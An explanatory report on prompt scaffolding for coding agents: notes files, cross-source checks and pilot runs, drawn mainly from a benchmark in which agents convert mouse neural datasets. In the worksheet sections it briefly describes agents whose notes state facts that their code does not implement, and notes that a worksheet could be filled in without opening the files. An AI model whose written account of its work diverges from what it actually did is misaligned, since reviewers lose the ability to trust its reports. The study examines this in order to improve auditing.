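# Notes Files, Cross-Checks and Pilot Runs for Coding Agents, and How Prompts Overfit to Benchmarks

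## Coding agents, structured prompts and the neuroscience data study

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs it and reacts to the output in a loop. The user gives it written instructions, called a prompt. Many prompts only state what the agent must produce. A structured prompt also sets out the steps the agent must follow, and may require it to keep a notes file, compare its sources before writing code, or try its program on a small sample before processing everything. These rules take time and computing. It is hard to measure whether they prevent errors, partly because people tend to write such prompts while watching results on a particular task, and can end up with instructions that suit that task better than any other.

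In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) tested agents with a prompt that included all three rules. The agents had to convert mouse brain recordings into one common format. The recordings had been released with eight papers, each of which arranged its data differently. Zhang and Branson first posted the study in May 2026 and revised it in October.

### What happens when an agent converts a file

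Suppose a researcher has a Matlab file named `mouse7.mat` and wants the animal's running speed as a plain table with one row per second. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the text to the model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, here one that lists the fields in the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the extended text back to the model.

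The output shows two fields, `t` and `speed`. The model writes a script, which crashes because `t` has one value fewer than `speed`. The error message goes into the text, the model corrects the script, and the second attempt works. When the model answers with an ordinary message instead of another tool call, the loop ends and the researcher has a table.

Nobody has yet established what units `speed` is in. It could be centimetres per second or raw counts from a sensor on the running wheel, and a script that assumes the wrong unit will still run without errors.

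An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request, so the text that the harness sends keeps growing. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, called its context window. Past a certain length, Codex replaces the text with a shorter substitute and continues from there. Besides passing messages, the harness supplies the tools, manages what the model sees and decides when the work is over. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness and the structured prompt together make up the scaffolding.

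A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets people compare agents. Zhang and Branson ran theirs on the Harbor framework. Harbor's *Core Concepts* describes a task as an instruction, a container (a self-contained software environment for the agent to work in) and a test script. This report calls one complete attempt by an agent at one task a run. Zhang and Branson call it a trial, as does Anthropic, but neuroscientists use that word for one repetition of an animal's task.

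For ordinary programming, a test script is fairly easy to find. In SWE-bench Verified, one of Anthropic's examples, the agent is given a reported fault in a popular Python project, and its solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Scientific data come with no such tests. Many decisions in converting the data have several defensible answers, and a subtle error can make the result useless for science without causing a crash. Much of the neuroscience study's design is meant to score this kind of work.

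### Eight datasets and one format

Laboratories store their recordings in many ways, so anyone reusing another group's data can spend a long time working out how the files fit together. Standard formats exist, including Neurodata Without Borders, whose name the study's title plays on. But a format flexible enough for every experiment is seldom self-explanatory, and few laboratories have the resources to document everything. Zhang and Branson saw coding agents as candidates for interpreting such data because agents read code and text quickly, including the details that people skim.

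The eight datasets differ in how scientists recorded the neurons, what the mice did and how the files look. Seven are named after a paper's first author and year (the Zhang in Zhang2025 is Yizi Zhang, not the Ling-Qi Zhang who led the benchmark). The eighth, Allen2P, comes from the Allen Institute's recordings of mice watching images. The table's counts come from the conversions that Zhang and Branson made by hand.

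| Dataset | Mice | Sessions | Neurons | Variables to predict from neural activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen2P | 37 | 236 | 41,390 | trial outcome, running speed, pupil diameter, image shown, image change |
| Lee2025 | 7 | 207 | 69,744 | position |
| Majnik2025 | 6 | 41 | 20,445 | motion energy (amount of movement on video) |
| Sosa2024 | 11 | 152 | about 138,000 | position, speed, licking, distance to reward, reward location, reward outcome |
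| Chen2024 | 28 | 173 | 69,453 | choice, outcome, early licking, tongue position |
| Hasnain2024 | 14 | 44 | 1,954 | context, outcome, lick direction, tongue velocity, paw velocity, motion energy |
| Zhang2025 | 135 | 441 | 72,417 | prior, choice, wheel speed, motion energy |
| Zhong2025 | 19 | 89 | about 4.1 million | licking, position, running speed, visual stimulus |

For each dataset, the agent received the paper, an extract of its methods, the original scientists' released code, the data and any existing documentation. The instructions specified which part of the dataset to use, which event to align each trial to (such as the appearance of a stimulus) and how much time around that event to keep. They also listed the variables to predict, with a rule for dividing continuous ones, such as speed, into classes.

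The result had to be a single Python data structure with the same layout for all eight datasets. It holds a list of sessions, each session holds a list of trials, and each trial is a grid of numbers with one row per neuron and one column per time step. Parallel lists hold the variables to predict and those the decoder may use as extra input. Other entries record each session's mouse, each neuron's brain region, and the width of the time steps.

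Because the converted datasets share a format, Zhang and Branson can test them all the same way. They train a linear decoder on every dataset, a statistical model that predicts the behavioural and task variables from neural activity. The decoder first computes *z* = *Wx*, where *x* is the activity of a session's *N* neurons at one time step and *W* is a 10 × *N* matrix specific to that session. This step reduces each session's recordings, which come from different neurons, to ten numbers per time step. For each variable, a linear classifier shared by all sessions then predicts a class from *z* concatenated with the extra inputs *u*. Training fits all the matrices together over 200 passes through the data. If an agent has shifted the behaviour by half a second relative to the neural activity, or mixed up two fields, accuracy should fall.

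Zhang and Branson tested two agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each agent made three runs on each dataset, for 24 runs per agent and 48 in all. Nobody was available to answer the agents' questions. Each run had a time limit of 24 hours, but the median Claude Code run took 56 minutes and used 12 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), while the median Codex run took 62 minutes and used 25 million. Zhang and Branson later tested the models' successors, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, too.

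### Scoring the product and scoring the decisions

Each conversion received two kinds of score. The outcome-based score depends only on the finished product. A program checks that the required files exist, that the data structure has the right shape, and that the agent's variables match those of the human reference solution one to one, with the same number of classes. It then compares five statistics with the reference. The number of mice must match exactly, while the numbers of sessions, trials and neurons and the median trial length may differ by up to 10%.

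The last check is decoder accuracy, measured as balanced accuracy. This is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes, so blind guessing among four classes scores 25% however common one of them is. Zhang and Branson retrained the decoder on their own conversion 20 times, each time with a different random split of the trials into training and validation sets, and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its accuracy. An agent's conversion has to reach at least μ − 4.5σ on every variable. Accuracy varied little between splits, so this threshold was typically still 96.8% of μ. A run succeeds end to end only if it passes all of these checks.

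A failed check does not always mean the agent made a mistake. In Chen2024 and Hasnain2024, the reference assigns missing or invalid data, such as data from moments when the camera lost track of the animal, to a separate class. All 12 agent runs on these datasets ignored or dropped such trials, so their number of classes did not match the reference. Zhang and Branson describe this as a difference in decision rather than a technical failure.

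Hence the second, process-based score, for which people judged the individual decisions behind each conversion. Zhang and Branson broke the eight tasks down into 206 questions. Which trials did the agent discard? From which raw field did it take the lick direction? How did it bring the video and the neural recording onto the same clock? Some questions also concerned wasteful code. With six runs per dataset, this makes 1,236 decisions. Both authors rated all of them independently, on five levels:

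- *incorrect*: an error
- *concerning*: not strictly wrong, but liable to make the data worse or less robust
- *ok*: valid, though not ideal
- *match*: the same as the reference
- *better*: an improvement on the reference

The interface presented the six answers to each question in random order and hid which agent and which run had produced them.

Once the top three levels count as acceptable and the bottom two as not, the raters agree on 90% of decisions. That figure flatters them somewhat. Each found roughly seven decisions in eight acceptable, and two people who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would already agree about 78% of the time. Of the 159 decisions that the first rater faulted, the second faulted only 95, or 60%. The raters had also written the reference solutions they were judging against. So the rubric gives a decent picture of how often agents go wrong overall,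 while the verdict on any single borderline decision depends a good deal on who gave it. (Zhang and Branson also tried agents as judges, with mixed results.)

### Why the prompt prescribes a procedure

Before the main experiment, agents guessed what fields meant from their names, as the agent with `mouse7.mat` might assume that `speed` is in centimetres per second. They also skipped basic consistency checks, such as comparing the number of animals in the converted data with the number in the paper. In response, Zhang and Branson wrote their structured prompt while working with one of the eight datasets.

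It runs to about 5,400 words and leads the agent through 14 steps, from setting up the workspace to tidying the documentation. Each step ends in a completion criterion, a stated condition that must hold before the agent may go on. Three requirements bear most directly on the early failures:

- The agent must keep a worksheet, a notes file with a fixed template that it creates before doing anything else and updates at every step.
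- Before it plans the conversion, it must carry out a cross-source check, in which it compares what the paper, the released code and the data show about the same facts and resolves every discrepancy.
- It must make a pilot run, converting two sessions and training the decoder on them, before it converts the full dataset.

All the agents in the main experiment worked under this prompt, so the experiment's baseline results only show how agents perform with the three requirements in place. To find out what the requirements contribute, Zhang and Branson made a separate comparison with shorter and revised prompts.

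### Baseline results

All 48 runs finished, though one Codex run on Majnik2025 failed to produce the single variable the decoder was supposed to predict. Eleven runs passed every outcome check, 5 of 24 for Claude Code and 6 of 24 for Codex, a difference far too small to rank the two. The successes clustered by dataset, with Codex passing three times on Zhang2025, twice on Majnik2025, once on Lee2025 and never on the other five.

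The individual decisions look much better. The first rater found 85% of Claude Code's decisions and 89% of Codex's acceptable. But a run averaged about 26 rated decisions, so even at 89% the rater faulted about three per run, and one wrong assumption can spoil a conversion for whoever uses it next.

Zhang and Branson sorted the faults by cause. Most were errors of scientific judgement about which trials and neurons to keep, what time resolution to use, how to compute a quantity from raw signals, or what an ambiguous field meant. Very few were failures to get code running. The agents did not clearly do better on datasets that had a standard format or an official software library for reading them, although eight datasets are too few to rule out a benefit. The agents often ignored those libraries and read the raw files directly.

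The same agent also made different mistakes from run to run. On more than a fifth of the questions, the best and worst of an agent's three runs were at least one level apart, and on about one in twenty they were three levels apart, the distance from *match* to *incorrect*. Zhong2025 shows how wide the spread can be. The reference keeps the full population of neurons so that later users can make their own selection. Codex filtered the neurons by a different rule in each of its three runs, keeping 7.4%, 8.7% and 2.5% of the reference number. The third run excluded the primary visual cortex entirely, even though the dataset is about mouse vision.

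The prompt may have partly caused that error. It instructed agents to match the processing in the paper, and the paper's scientists had selected neurons for specific analyses of their own. In their revised prompt, Zhang and Branson ask agents to match the processing only "when applicable".

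## Requiring the agent to keep a notes file

Under Zhang and Branson's structured prompt, the agent should start every run by creating a file called `CONVERSION_NOTES.md` and copying a template into it, before looking at any code or data. The agent fills in this worksheet as it works.

Several other texts around a coding agent resemble a worksheet:

- A context file, such as `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, holds standing instructions about a project. People usually write it before the run (and researchers have tested separately whether it helps), whereas the agent writes the worksheet during the run. A context file can set the rules for a notes file. In an example from Vaughan (2026), in *Ledger-Based Self-Orchestration*, a person uses `AGENTS.md` to lay down that agents may add to `notes.md` but not rewrite it, and must label every entry with their role and the time.
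- Reasoning text is what a model writes to itself before it answers or calls a tool. It follows no template. Researchers can sometimes store it and read it afterwards, but the agent does not keep it as a file that it can reopen and correct.
- An automatic log records every message, command and output. Harbor's *trajectory format*, for instance, stores a run as a list of steps, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or the agent, along with the tokens used and the cost. The agent has no say in what goes into the log, which makes it better evidence of what the agent did. But a log of several hundred steps is very long, and someone who wants to know why the agent dropped a group of trials may have to read a good deal of it.

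### The template

The worksheet has a heading for each of the workflow's 14 steps, numbered 0 to 13. Under each heading, the agent marks the step as not started, in progress or complete, and fills in tables and notes. A line that begins "Done when" gives each step's completion criterion.

| Step | What the agent writes down | When it may go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Setup | contents of the working directory | the worksheet exists and Python runs |
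| 1. Released code | important functions, where they are and what they do | it has documented the key functions |
| 2. Data files | file structure; numbers of neurons, mice, sessions and trials | it has documented structure, size and variables |
| 3. Paper | the same numbers as the paper reports them, each with a quotation; rules for excluding neurons and trials | it has documented the expected numbers and the processing |
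| 4. Consistency | disagreements between code, data and paper, with a resolution for each | no discrepancy remains |
| 5. Plan | the source of every variable, decisions with reasons, planned checks | every variable has a source |
| 6. Script | implementation notes, slow passages in the code | the script runs without errors |
| 7–8. Pilot run | sample statistics, estimated running time, decoder accuracy | the sample files exist and accuracy is above chance |
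| 9. Full conversion | statistics from the paper, code, source data and converted data, side by side | all of them agree |
| 10. First review | every check and its result | no issue remains |
| 11–12. Full decoder training and second review | accuracy for each variable, against chance and the paper | no issue remains |
| 13. Cleanup | final documentation | the worksheet is complete and a readme file exists |

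Steps 0 to 5 come before the agent writes any conversion code. The prompt adds checkpoints between steps. Before Step 1, the agent must use a shell command to confirm that the worksheet exists, and stop to create it if it doesn't. Later checkpoints require the agent to bring the current section up to date, and from Step 7 on they also require specific output files to exist.

The agent alone decides whether it has met a criterion. It can easily check that a file exists, but if it wrongly believes it has resolved all discrepancies, it will still mark Step 4 complete. After the run, the automatic tests check only that the worksheet exists and is not empty.

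The template also covers quantities in much more detail than meanings. The agent enters the total number of trials in Steps 2, 3 and 9. The instructions for Step 2 tell the agent to work out what each variable means, but the template has no column for how the agent worked this out. An agent converting `mouse7.mat` could fill in every table correctly without recording why it took `speed` to be in centimetres per second.

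### Memory, inspection and audit

A worksheet might help in three quite different ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The notes file could serve as memory. When the text of a run outgrows the model's context window, the harness has to shorten it, and a fact that the agent found early on may disappear. The file helps only if the agent recorded the fact and later reopens the file to use it instead of searching again. A direct test would be to take the file away on very long tasks and count the late errors about facts that the agent had already established.

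The neuroscience agents may not have needed a notes file. The median run took 180 steps with Claude Code and 340 with Codex. Their token totals, which must count the same text again each time the harness resends it, average roughly 70,000 tokens per step, which fits in both models' context windows. Forgetting was probably not the main danger in a typical run, though it may have been in the longest ones.

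The worksheet could also make the agent look at the relevant files before it writes code. This seems closer to what Zhang and Branson had in mind, since they wrote the prompt after seeing agents guess what fields meant from their names. If it works, the log will show the agent opening those files before it writes the script, and the worksheet will contain values that the agent could only have got from them. The agent should also make fewer errors from guessing what fields mean. An agent can defeat the purpose by filling in the headings after it finishes the script, or by writing something plausible without opening the files.

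Finally, the worksheet could leave a record for a person to audit. A reader who has both the worksheet and the script should then find mistakes faster than one who has only the script. The danger is that a tidy worksheet reassures the reader about a script that does something else, or that the agent's explanations are simply false. Zhang and Branson gave their agent judges the worksheet, the script and the full log of each run. Judges without a reference solution still missed many of the decisions that the first human rater had faulted: the Claude judge caught 28% of them and the Codex judge 56%. No judge worked without the worksheet, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the errors easy to see. (How much it would help a human auditor is a separate matter, which the study did not test.)

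Zhang and Branson's comparison with a shorter prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of the worksheet, because the short prompt leaves out the template, the rule about creating the file first and the whole 14-step workflow all at once. It still requires the agent to produce `CONVERSION_NOTES.md`. A later version drops the notes file too, along with several other requirements.

### Six correct notes and six wrong programs

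On the Allen2P dataset, all six agents wrote down the fact they needed and then wrote programs that didn't use it.

The fact concerns the words "session" and "experiment". In the Allen Institute's *Visual Behavior Ophys Dataset Overview*, a session is one continuous recording, and an experiment is one imaging plane within it, a flat layer of brain tissue that the microscope scans. Sessions and experiments each have their own identification numbers. The number of experiments in a session depends on the microscope. According to the Allen Institute's *Identifying experiments and sessions of interest using the data manifest*, one type records a single plane per session, and the other records up to eight.

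Suppose the second type records three planes at once, containing 40, 25 and 35 neurons, while a mouse completes 300 trials. The Allen Institute releases each plane as a separate file, so a correct conversion has to gather the three files that share a session number, stack their neurons into one grid and copy the behaviour once. All six agents instead created a new session for each entry in the list of experiments.

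| | Correct conversion | The agents' method |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 3 |
| Neurons in each session | 100 | 40, 25 and 35 |
| Trials | 300 | 900 |
| Neurons in total | 100 | 100 |

The decoder fits a separate matrix for every session, so after the split it can predict the mouse's running speed from 40 neurons, from 25 or from 35, but never from all 100 together. Nobody using the converted data could study how neurons in different planes fire together, because the session list doesn't show that the three recordings were simultaneous. The mouse's behaviour also appears three times, as if it had done three times as many trials.

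The mistake does not change the total number of neurons, and checking the number of sessions can also fail to reveal it. Splitting recordings can only increase the number of sessions, yet one Claude Code run had 14% fewer than the reference. Its neuron count was 29% too low, so the run had presumably also left out recordings that the reference kept, which hid the effect of the splitting.

Most errors in the study varied from run to run, so it is unusual that this one appeared in all six. Zhang and Branson point out that "experiment" and "session" are practically interchangeable in many datasets, which encourages the shortcut. The file layout probably made the error more likely, since a program that simply loops over the files groups the data incorrectly.

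Every agent found the distinction before writing its script, so the worksheet succeeded, or at least did not fail, in making the agents look. Poor memory is not a convincing explanation for the error either, since the script from one Codex run loads both identification numbers into the same record but never uses the session number to combine anything. The agents recorded the distinction but did not write the code that should have depended on it, and nothing in the template forces them to. All six programs were wrong on this point, but an auditor who read only the worksheets would have been reassured about it.

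Zhang and Branson's revised prompt adds the sentence "Your code must implement the decisions as you describe them." This addresses the problem but still relies on the agent to enforce it. A worksheet could also require a test next to each important fact. Here, the test would check that no two sessions in the converted data share a session number in the source. It takes one line of code and fails if any recording has been split, even if the agent has also left out other recordings.

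### Notes that carry over to the next run

A worksheet normally serves a single run. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Meta and Harvard, first released in December 2025, that also keeps notes from one run to the next. The harness logs the whole session, and a separate note-taking agent, rather than the programming agent, later condenses the log into short text files in folders that future runs can search.

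The note-taking agent also records failures, in what Wong and colleagues call hindsight notes. These cover error messages, crashes and failed approaches, along with the eventual fix or the reason for giving up. When a similar error occurs later, the programming agent can look up what worked. One such note concerns Open Library, an online book catalogue whose search system treats an asterisk in an author's name as a wildcard, so a search for "John*" also returns "Johnny". The note explains when to escape the asterisk and when not to, and includes code for both cases.

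Wong and colleagues tested the notes on tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. They ran their agent on the tasks, kept the 151 for which the note-taking agent had found something worth writing down, and ran those again with the notes available. The average number of turns fell from 64 to 61 and token use fell from 104,000 to 93,000, while the share of tasks solved rose from 53.0% to 54.4%.

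That rise amounts to about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Wong and colleagues did not do a second run without notes for comparison, so the savings in turns and tokens may also partly reflect ordinary variation. The test was also about as favourable to the notes as possible, because the agent was repeating tasks it had already attempted, with notes about those same tasks, and some of the notes contained code for the repair. A new task in the same project would probably benefit less. They chose this design because no public benchmark measures memory in coding agents, and the test does show that the notes did no obvious harm.

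The system also has a working memory for use within a run. The agent keeps files such as `analysis.md` and `todo.md`, and when the context window fills up, another agent replaces the older messages with a structured summary of goals, decisions, errors and remaining work. Wong and colleagues switched the files and summaries on and off together on 100 tasks. With both on, the share solved rose from 42.0% to 48.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but only from 51.0% to 51.6% for the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Many runs without them overflowed the context window, so the comparison includes only tasks that the agent could finish without this help. It therefore leaves out the cases where memory should matter most, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the files rather than the summaries.

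A smaller test examined whether the quality of the summaries matters. On 50 long tasks, the agent solved 26 when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the summaries and 22 when the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku did. A difference of four tasks is too small to be conclusive, but one pair of summaries shows how a weaker summary could hurt the agent. The task was to make a program's commands return errors instead of quitting, to allow a simulated login for tests, and to use network addresses assigned while the program runs. Sonnet's statement of the requirements included all three, while Haiku's included only the first, although the two summaries were about the same length.

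### A file ledger as the only shared memory

In the systems described so far, the agent has its recent conversation to rely on as well as its notes. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, first posted in August and revised in September, took the conversation away. Their system solves a programming problem through a series of separate calls to one model, each starting with an empty context. Whatever one call passes on to the next has to go through a shared folder, the ledger, which contains five files:

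- `task.md`: the problem statement
- `plan.md`: the overall strategy
- `tasks.json`: a copy of the current task list
- `notes.md`: ideas, findings and partial proofs
- `solution.py`: the latest version of the program

Some calls act as a manager and others as workers. The manager reads the problem, writes a strategy of three to six sentences and proposes a few tasks. The first worker identifies the main difficulty, lists possible approaches and pitfalls, and adds them to `notes.md`, but is not allowed to write a solution. The manager then updates the task list and picks one task, and a fresh worker carries it out, rewriting both the program and the notes. Of the 100 problems, 73 came with sample tests that the system could run. For these, the harness runs the tests and reports the result to the manager, which cannot declare the problem solved while a test is failing. This cycle can repeat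 up to ten times.

In an earlier version of the system, workers could only add to the notes, which grew without limit. Now each worker replaces them with an edited version of at most 8,000 characters. This keeps the notes short enough to read in full, but a careless worker can delete something a later one needs.

Gao and colleagues compared the ledger system with a single call to the same model on 100 recent hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming tasks. The scores are averages over five passes through the problems, and the costs are for one pass.

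| Model | Solved in one call | Solved with the ledger | Cost of one call per problem, whole set | Cost with the ledger, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |

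All five gains are too large to be explained by chance, but they come from the whole system. The ledger runs made several attempts, divided the work into parts and got feedback from tests, while the single call did none of this. The ledger runs also produced about three times as much output on average. Gao and colleagues did not try to equalise the compute or test a version without `notes.md`.

The transcripts partly show what the files contributed. On one problem, Qwen3.8-27B found the right mathematical formulation in a single call, but then kept going over edge cases until it had used all 250,000 tokens, without writing a program. In the ledger system, the same model put the same formulation into `plan.md`, and a worker turned it into a correct solution. Saving an idea to a file before the budget runs out helps, but it explains only part of the gain. The model produced no code in 35 of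 its 500 single-call attempts. The ledger system solved 28 of those, which accounts for 5.6 points of the system's gain of 25.6 percentage points.

Written notes can also replace reasoning text. Gao and colleagues tested some models with reasoning switched off, using the earlier version of the system, which ran no tests. The ledger raised Kimi-K3's score from 33.4% to 65.0%. With reasoning on, the model scored 86% with or without the ledger, in a single pass. Apparently it gained little from planning in a file when it could already plan in its reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B showed the opposite pattern, also in single passes. The ledger raised its score by 18 points with reasoning on, where it tended to use up its budget deliberating, and lowered it by 8 points with reasoning off.

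Qwen3.6-35B used a particular optimisation to solve one problem in a single call, but failed the same problem in the ledger system. There, it considered the optimisation during the brainstorm, rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower method, which a worker then implemented with a bug. Unlike the Allen agents, which did not act on a correct note, this worker followed a bad plan. Because every worker inherits the notes and the current program, an early mistake can affect all the later calls. Gao and colleagues suggest giving some workers only the problem statement, so that the manager can compare an independent attempt with the others, but they have not tested this.

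## Checking sources against each other

The agents that converted Allen2P knew the relevant fact but didn't use it. In other conversions, agents got the facts wrong, often because they misunderstood what a field in the data meant. Zhang and Branson try to prevent this by instructing agents in the prompt to check the paper, the released code and the data against each other.

Suppose the `speed` field in `mouse7.mat` runs from 0 to 4,000, but according to the paper the mice ran at up to 50 centimetres per second. An agent that assumed the field was in centimetres per second now has to explain the mismatch, since 4,000 centimetres per second is 144 kilometres per hour, which is too fast for a mouse.

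This comparison tests the assumption because the two sources would differ if it were wrong. Row counts for `speed` and the converted table would be no help, since they would be the same whatever the units. The sources must also not rest on the same guess. If the agent guesses that the units are centimetres per second, writes this in a readme, and later compares its script with the readme, the two will agree even if the guess is wrong.

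### The comparison that the prompt requires

The agent fills in the worksheet's table of discrepancies before it plans the conversion. The prompt instructs it to look especially for disagreements about the experimental and behavioural variables, the processing, and the rules for excluding data.

After the full conversion, the agent checks its counts against the paper's, then compares its script with the released code stage by stage. It also checks at least one value each from the neural, input and output data against the original files, without using its own conversion code.

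That last check can catch a slip, such as a shift by one trial, but it is much less likely to catch a misreading. An agent that has misunderstood a field will probably read the same field from the original file and find that the numbers match.

### The side the mouse licked

In each trial of Hasnain2024, the task instructs the mouse to lick left or right, and the agent has to produce a label for the side it actually licked. The Matlab file has true-or-false fields called `bp.R` and `bp.L`. They look like lick directions, but they hold the side the mouse was told to lick. Two more fields, `bp.hit` and `bp.miss`, record whether it licked the correct side. The mouse therefore licked right when

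(R and hit) or (L and miss).

| Instructed side | Outcome | Side licked | Label from `bp.R` alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | hit | right | right |
| right | miss | left | right (wrong) |
| left | hit | left | left |
| left | miss | right | left (wrong) |

Using `bp.R` directly mislabels every miss. Researchers need these trials to separate neurons that represent the instruction from neurons that represent the movement, because the instruction and the movement always match on a hit.

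Four of the six runs made this mistake. Of the other two, Claude Code's first run combined the four fields as in the formula. Codex's second run used the timed lick events in `bp.ev.lickL` and `bp.ev.lickR` and took the first lick after the go cue. This method also identifies trials in which the mouse never licked. The formula returns "false" for those trials, so they could be miscounted as left licks.

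Comparing totals may not reveal the error. Suppose a mouse is instructed to lick right on 100 trials and left on 100, and licks the wrong side on 20 of each. It licks right 80 + 20 = 100 times, which is also the number of trials where `bp.R` is true. The totals match even though `bp.R` gives the wrong lick direction on 40 of the 200 trials.

Comparing `bp.R` with the lick events would have exposed the mistake. If `bp.R` were the lick direction, it should match the first lick on practically all of the 200 trials, but in this example it matches on only 160. Both fields are in the same file, but they are independent sources here because `bp.R` records the instruction and the lick events record the mouse's behaviour. None of the four runs compared `bp.R` with the fields around it.

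Decoder accuracy didn't separate the mislabelled runs from the correct ones either. The four mislabelled runs scored 4% to 7% above the reference on lick direction, though this comparison is loose because the agents left out the reference's extra class for missing data. One of the two correct runs had the highest score of the six, and the other had the lowest.

### A plus sign that means left

Zhang2025 uses data from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups. A stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. The `choice` field contains +1, −1, or 0 for no response. Here +1 means left, although most people would expect positive numbers to mean right.

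All three Claude Code runs assumed the usual convention and swapped the labels. One added a comment to its script stating that −1 means left, which a later reader could easily mistake for documentation. All three Codex runs found the correct convention in the source code of ibllib, the consortium's software library.

Even the library takes some care to interpret. The description of `choice` in ibllib gives −1 as a turn "towards the left" and +1 as a turn "towards the right", which seems to support the wrong reading. But it also contains a rule for trials that the mouse got right:

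choice = −sign(position)

According to the International Brain Laboratory's *Computing the stimulus position using the wheel*, the stimulus appears at −35° or +35°, with negative angles to the left. For a stimulus on the left, the rule gives −sign(−35) = +1. The mouse has to move that stimulus right to centre it, so "towards the right" describes the movement, even though the mouse has chosen the stimulus on the left. An agent that read only the description could think it confirmed the agent's mistaken interpretation.

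An agent can settle the question from the data alone. On trials where the stimulus was on the left and the mouse responded correctly, the mouse must have chosen left. The field contains +1 on those trials, so +1 means left. In *Question about Steinmetz data*, a thread on the forum Neurostars, people using a related mouse dataset also had "lots of argument" over the sign. They settled it by comparing the responses with the contrast of the two stimuli. When the stimulus on the right had higher contrast, the correct response was −1.

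Training a decoder cannot reveal that the left and right labels are swapped. The decoder computes a score for each side and picks the higher. If the weights for the two scores are exchanged in a decoder trained on the correct labels, it does exactly as well on the swapped labels, because each prediction flips along with its label. Balanced accuracy doesn't change either. If the decoder was correct on 70% of left choices and 60% of right choices, the swap exchanges these two figures and their average is still 65%.

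The swap can't be why the three Claude Code runs scored 6% to 9% below the reference on choice. They had also kept roughly seven to eight times as many neurons as the reference, and their accuracy on another variable, the prior, fell by 10% to 12%. The swap does harm only when someone uses the direction. For example, a researcher who asked whether neurons in the left half of the brain fire more before choices to the right would get the opposite answer.

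### Which errors a comparison can catch

Zhang and Branson sorted the decisions rated *incorrect* or *concerning* into five categories, with a sixth for the few that fitted nowhere.

| Category | What the agent does wrong | Example | What a cross-source check can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER | keeps or discards the wrong neurons, trials or sessions | Codex keeps under 9% of the neurons in Zhong2025 | reveal a mismatch with published counts |
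| TIME_RES | chooses unsuitable time steps or combines recordings with different rates badly | one Allen2P run averages the activity over 750 milliseconds | confirm the recording rate, but not choose the time step |
| PROCESS | derives a variable from raw signals by a poor procedure | one Chen2024 run uses raw tongue positions, including moments when the tongue was hidden | reveal a step that the released code has and the agent's script lacks |
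| ASSUME | holds a false belief about what the data contain | the sign of `choice` | contradict the belief |
| VARNAME | gets a false belief from a confusing name | `bp.R` | contradict the belief |

The check works best for ASSUME and VARNAME errors, because in both the agent gets a fact wrong, and another source often records that fact correctly. (The Allen2P session error belongs to both categories.) The check can also help with some PROCESS errors, for instance when timestamps show that a camera dropped video frames.

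Many FILTER and TIME_RES decisions depend on judgement. Several time steps may be defensible for the same recording, and no source can show which is right for a new purpose. Comparing sources can even encourage a bad choice. In Zhong2025, the paper's own selection of neurons may have encouraged one.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tests how strongly names can influence Opus 4.6, the model behind the main Claude Code runs, using physics programs with deliberately wrong variable names, such as "attraction" for a repelling force. In readable code, the model identified one reversed name from the signs in the formulas and two swapped names from the shapes of the objects. But when it had to reconstruct a scrambled 130-line program, its version still contained all the wrong names. This small case study suggests that the model can work out a variable's meaning from the surrounding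 logic but doesn't always do so.

### Why the errors got past the check

The errors most likely survived because an instruction to compare sources doesn't identify which facts are in doubt. The agent has to list discrepancies on the worksheet, but if it assumes `bp.R` is the lick direction, it has none to report. The paper describes mice that lick left or right, and the file has fields called L and R, so the two seem to agree. To find the error, the agent would first have to wonder whether R could mean something else.

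The prompt suggests loading the raw data and checking the labels of three particular trials, but only if decoder accuracy is low. Accuracy on lick direction was not low. The three trials might also all have been hits.

Models given a general instruction to compare a paper with its code can miss many discrepancies. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers, mostly about AI, and their code. The discrepancies came from problems that users had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and from published attempts to reproduce results. The best two of the 22 models tested found 46.7% of them.

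The models were much better at avoiding false alarms. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked reports that did not match any known discrepancy in 20 papers, and found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were genuine. A short list may therefore be accurate but omit half of the actual discrepancies.

All the models did worse when Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper, but the best ones kept about half their success rate on the real discrepancies. These models could use comments and readme files in the code, or what they had learned about the paper in training. So a model can correctly report some discrepancies without comparing the paper with the code.

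The hardest discrepancies to find were those where the code does something important that the paper never mentions. A model that checks each statement in the paper against the code has no statement to lead it to these omissions. The meaning of `bp.R` is similarly hard to check because papers seldom explain the field names in their data files.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, tested whether it helps to tell the model to check both from paper to code and from code to paper. They used the same 92 discrepancies and GPT-5.4, the model used in the main Codex runs. Recall is the share of known discrepancies found, and precision is the share of counted reports that were valid.

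| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to compare in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
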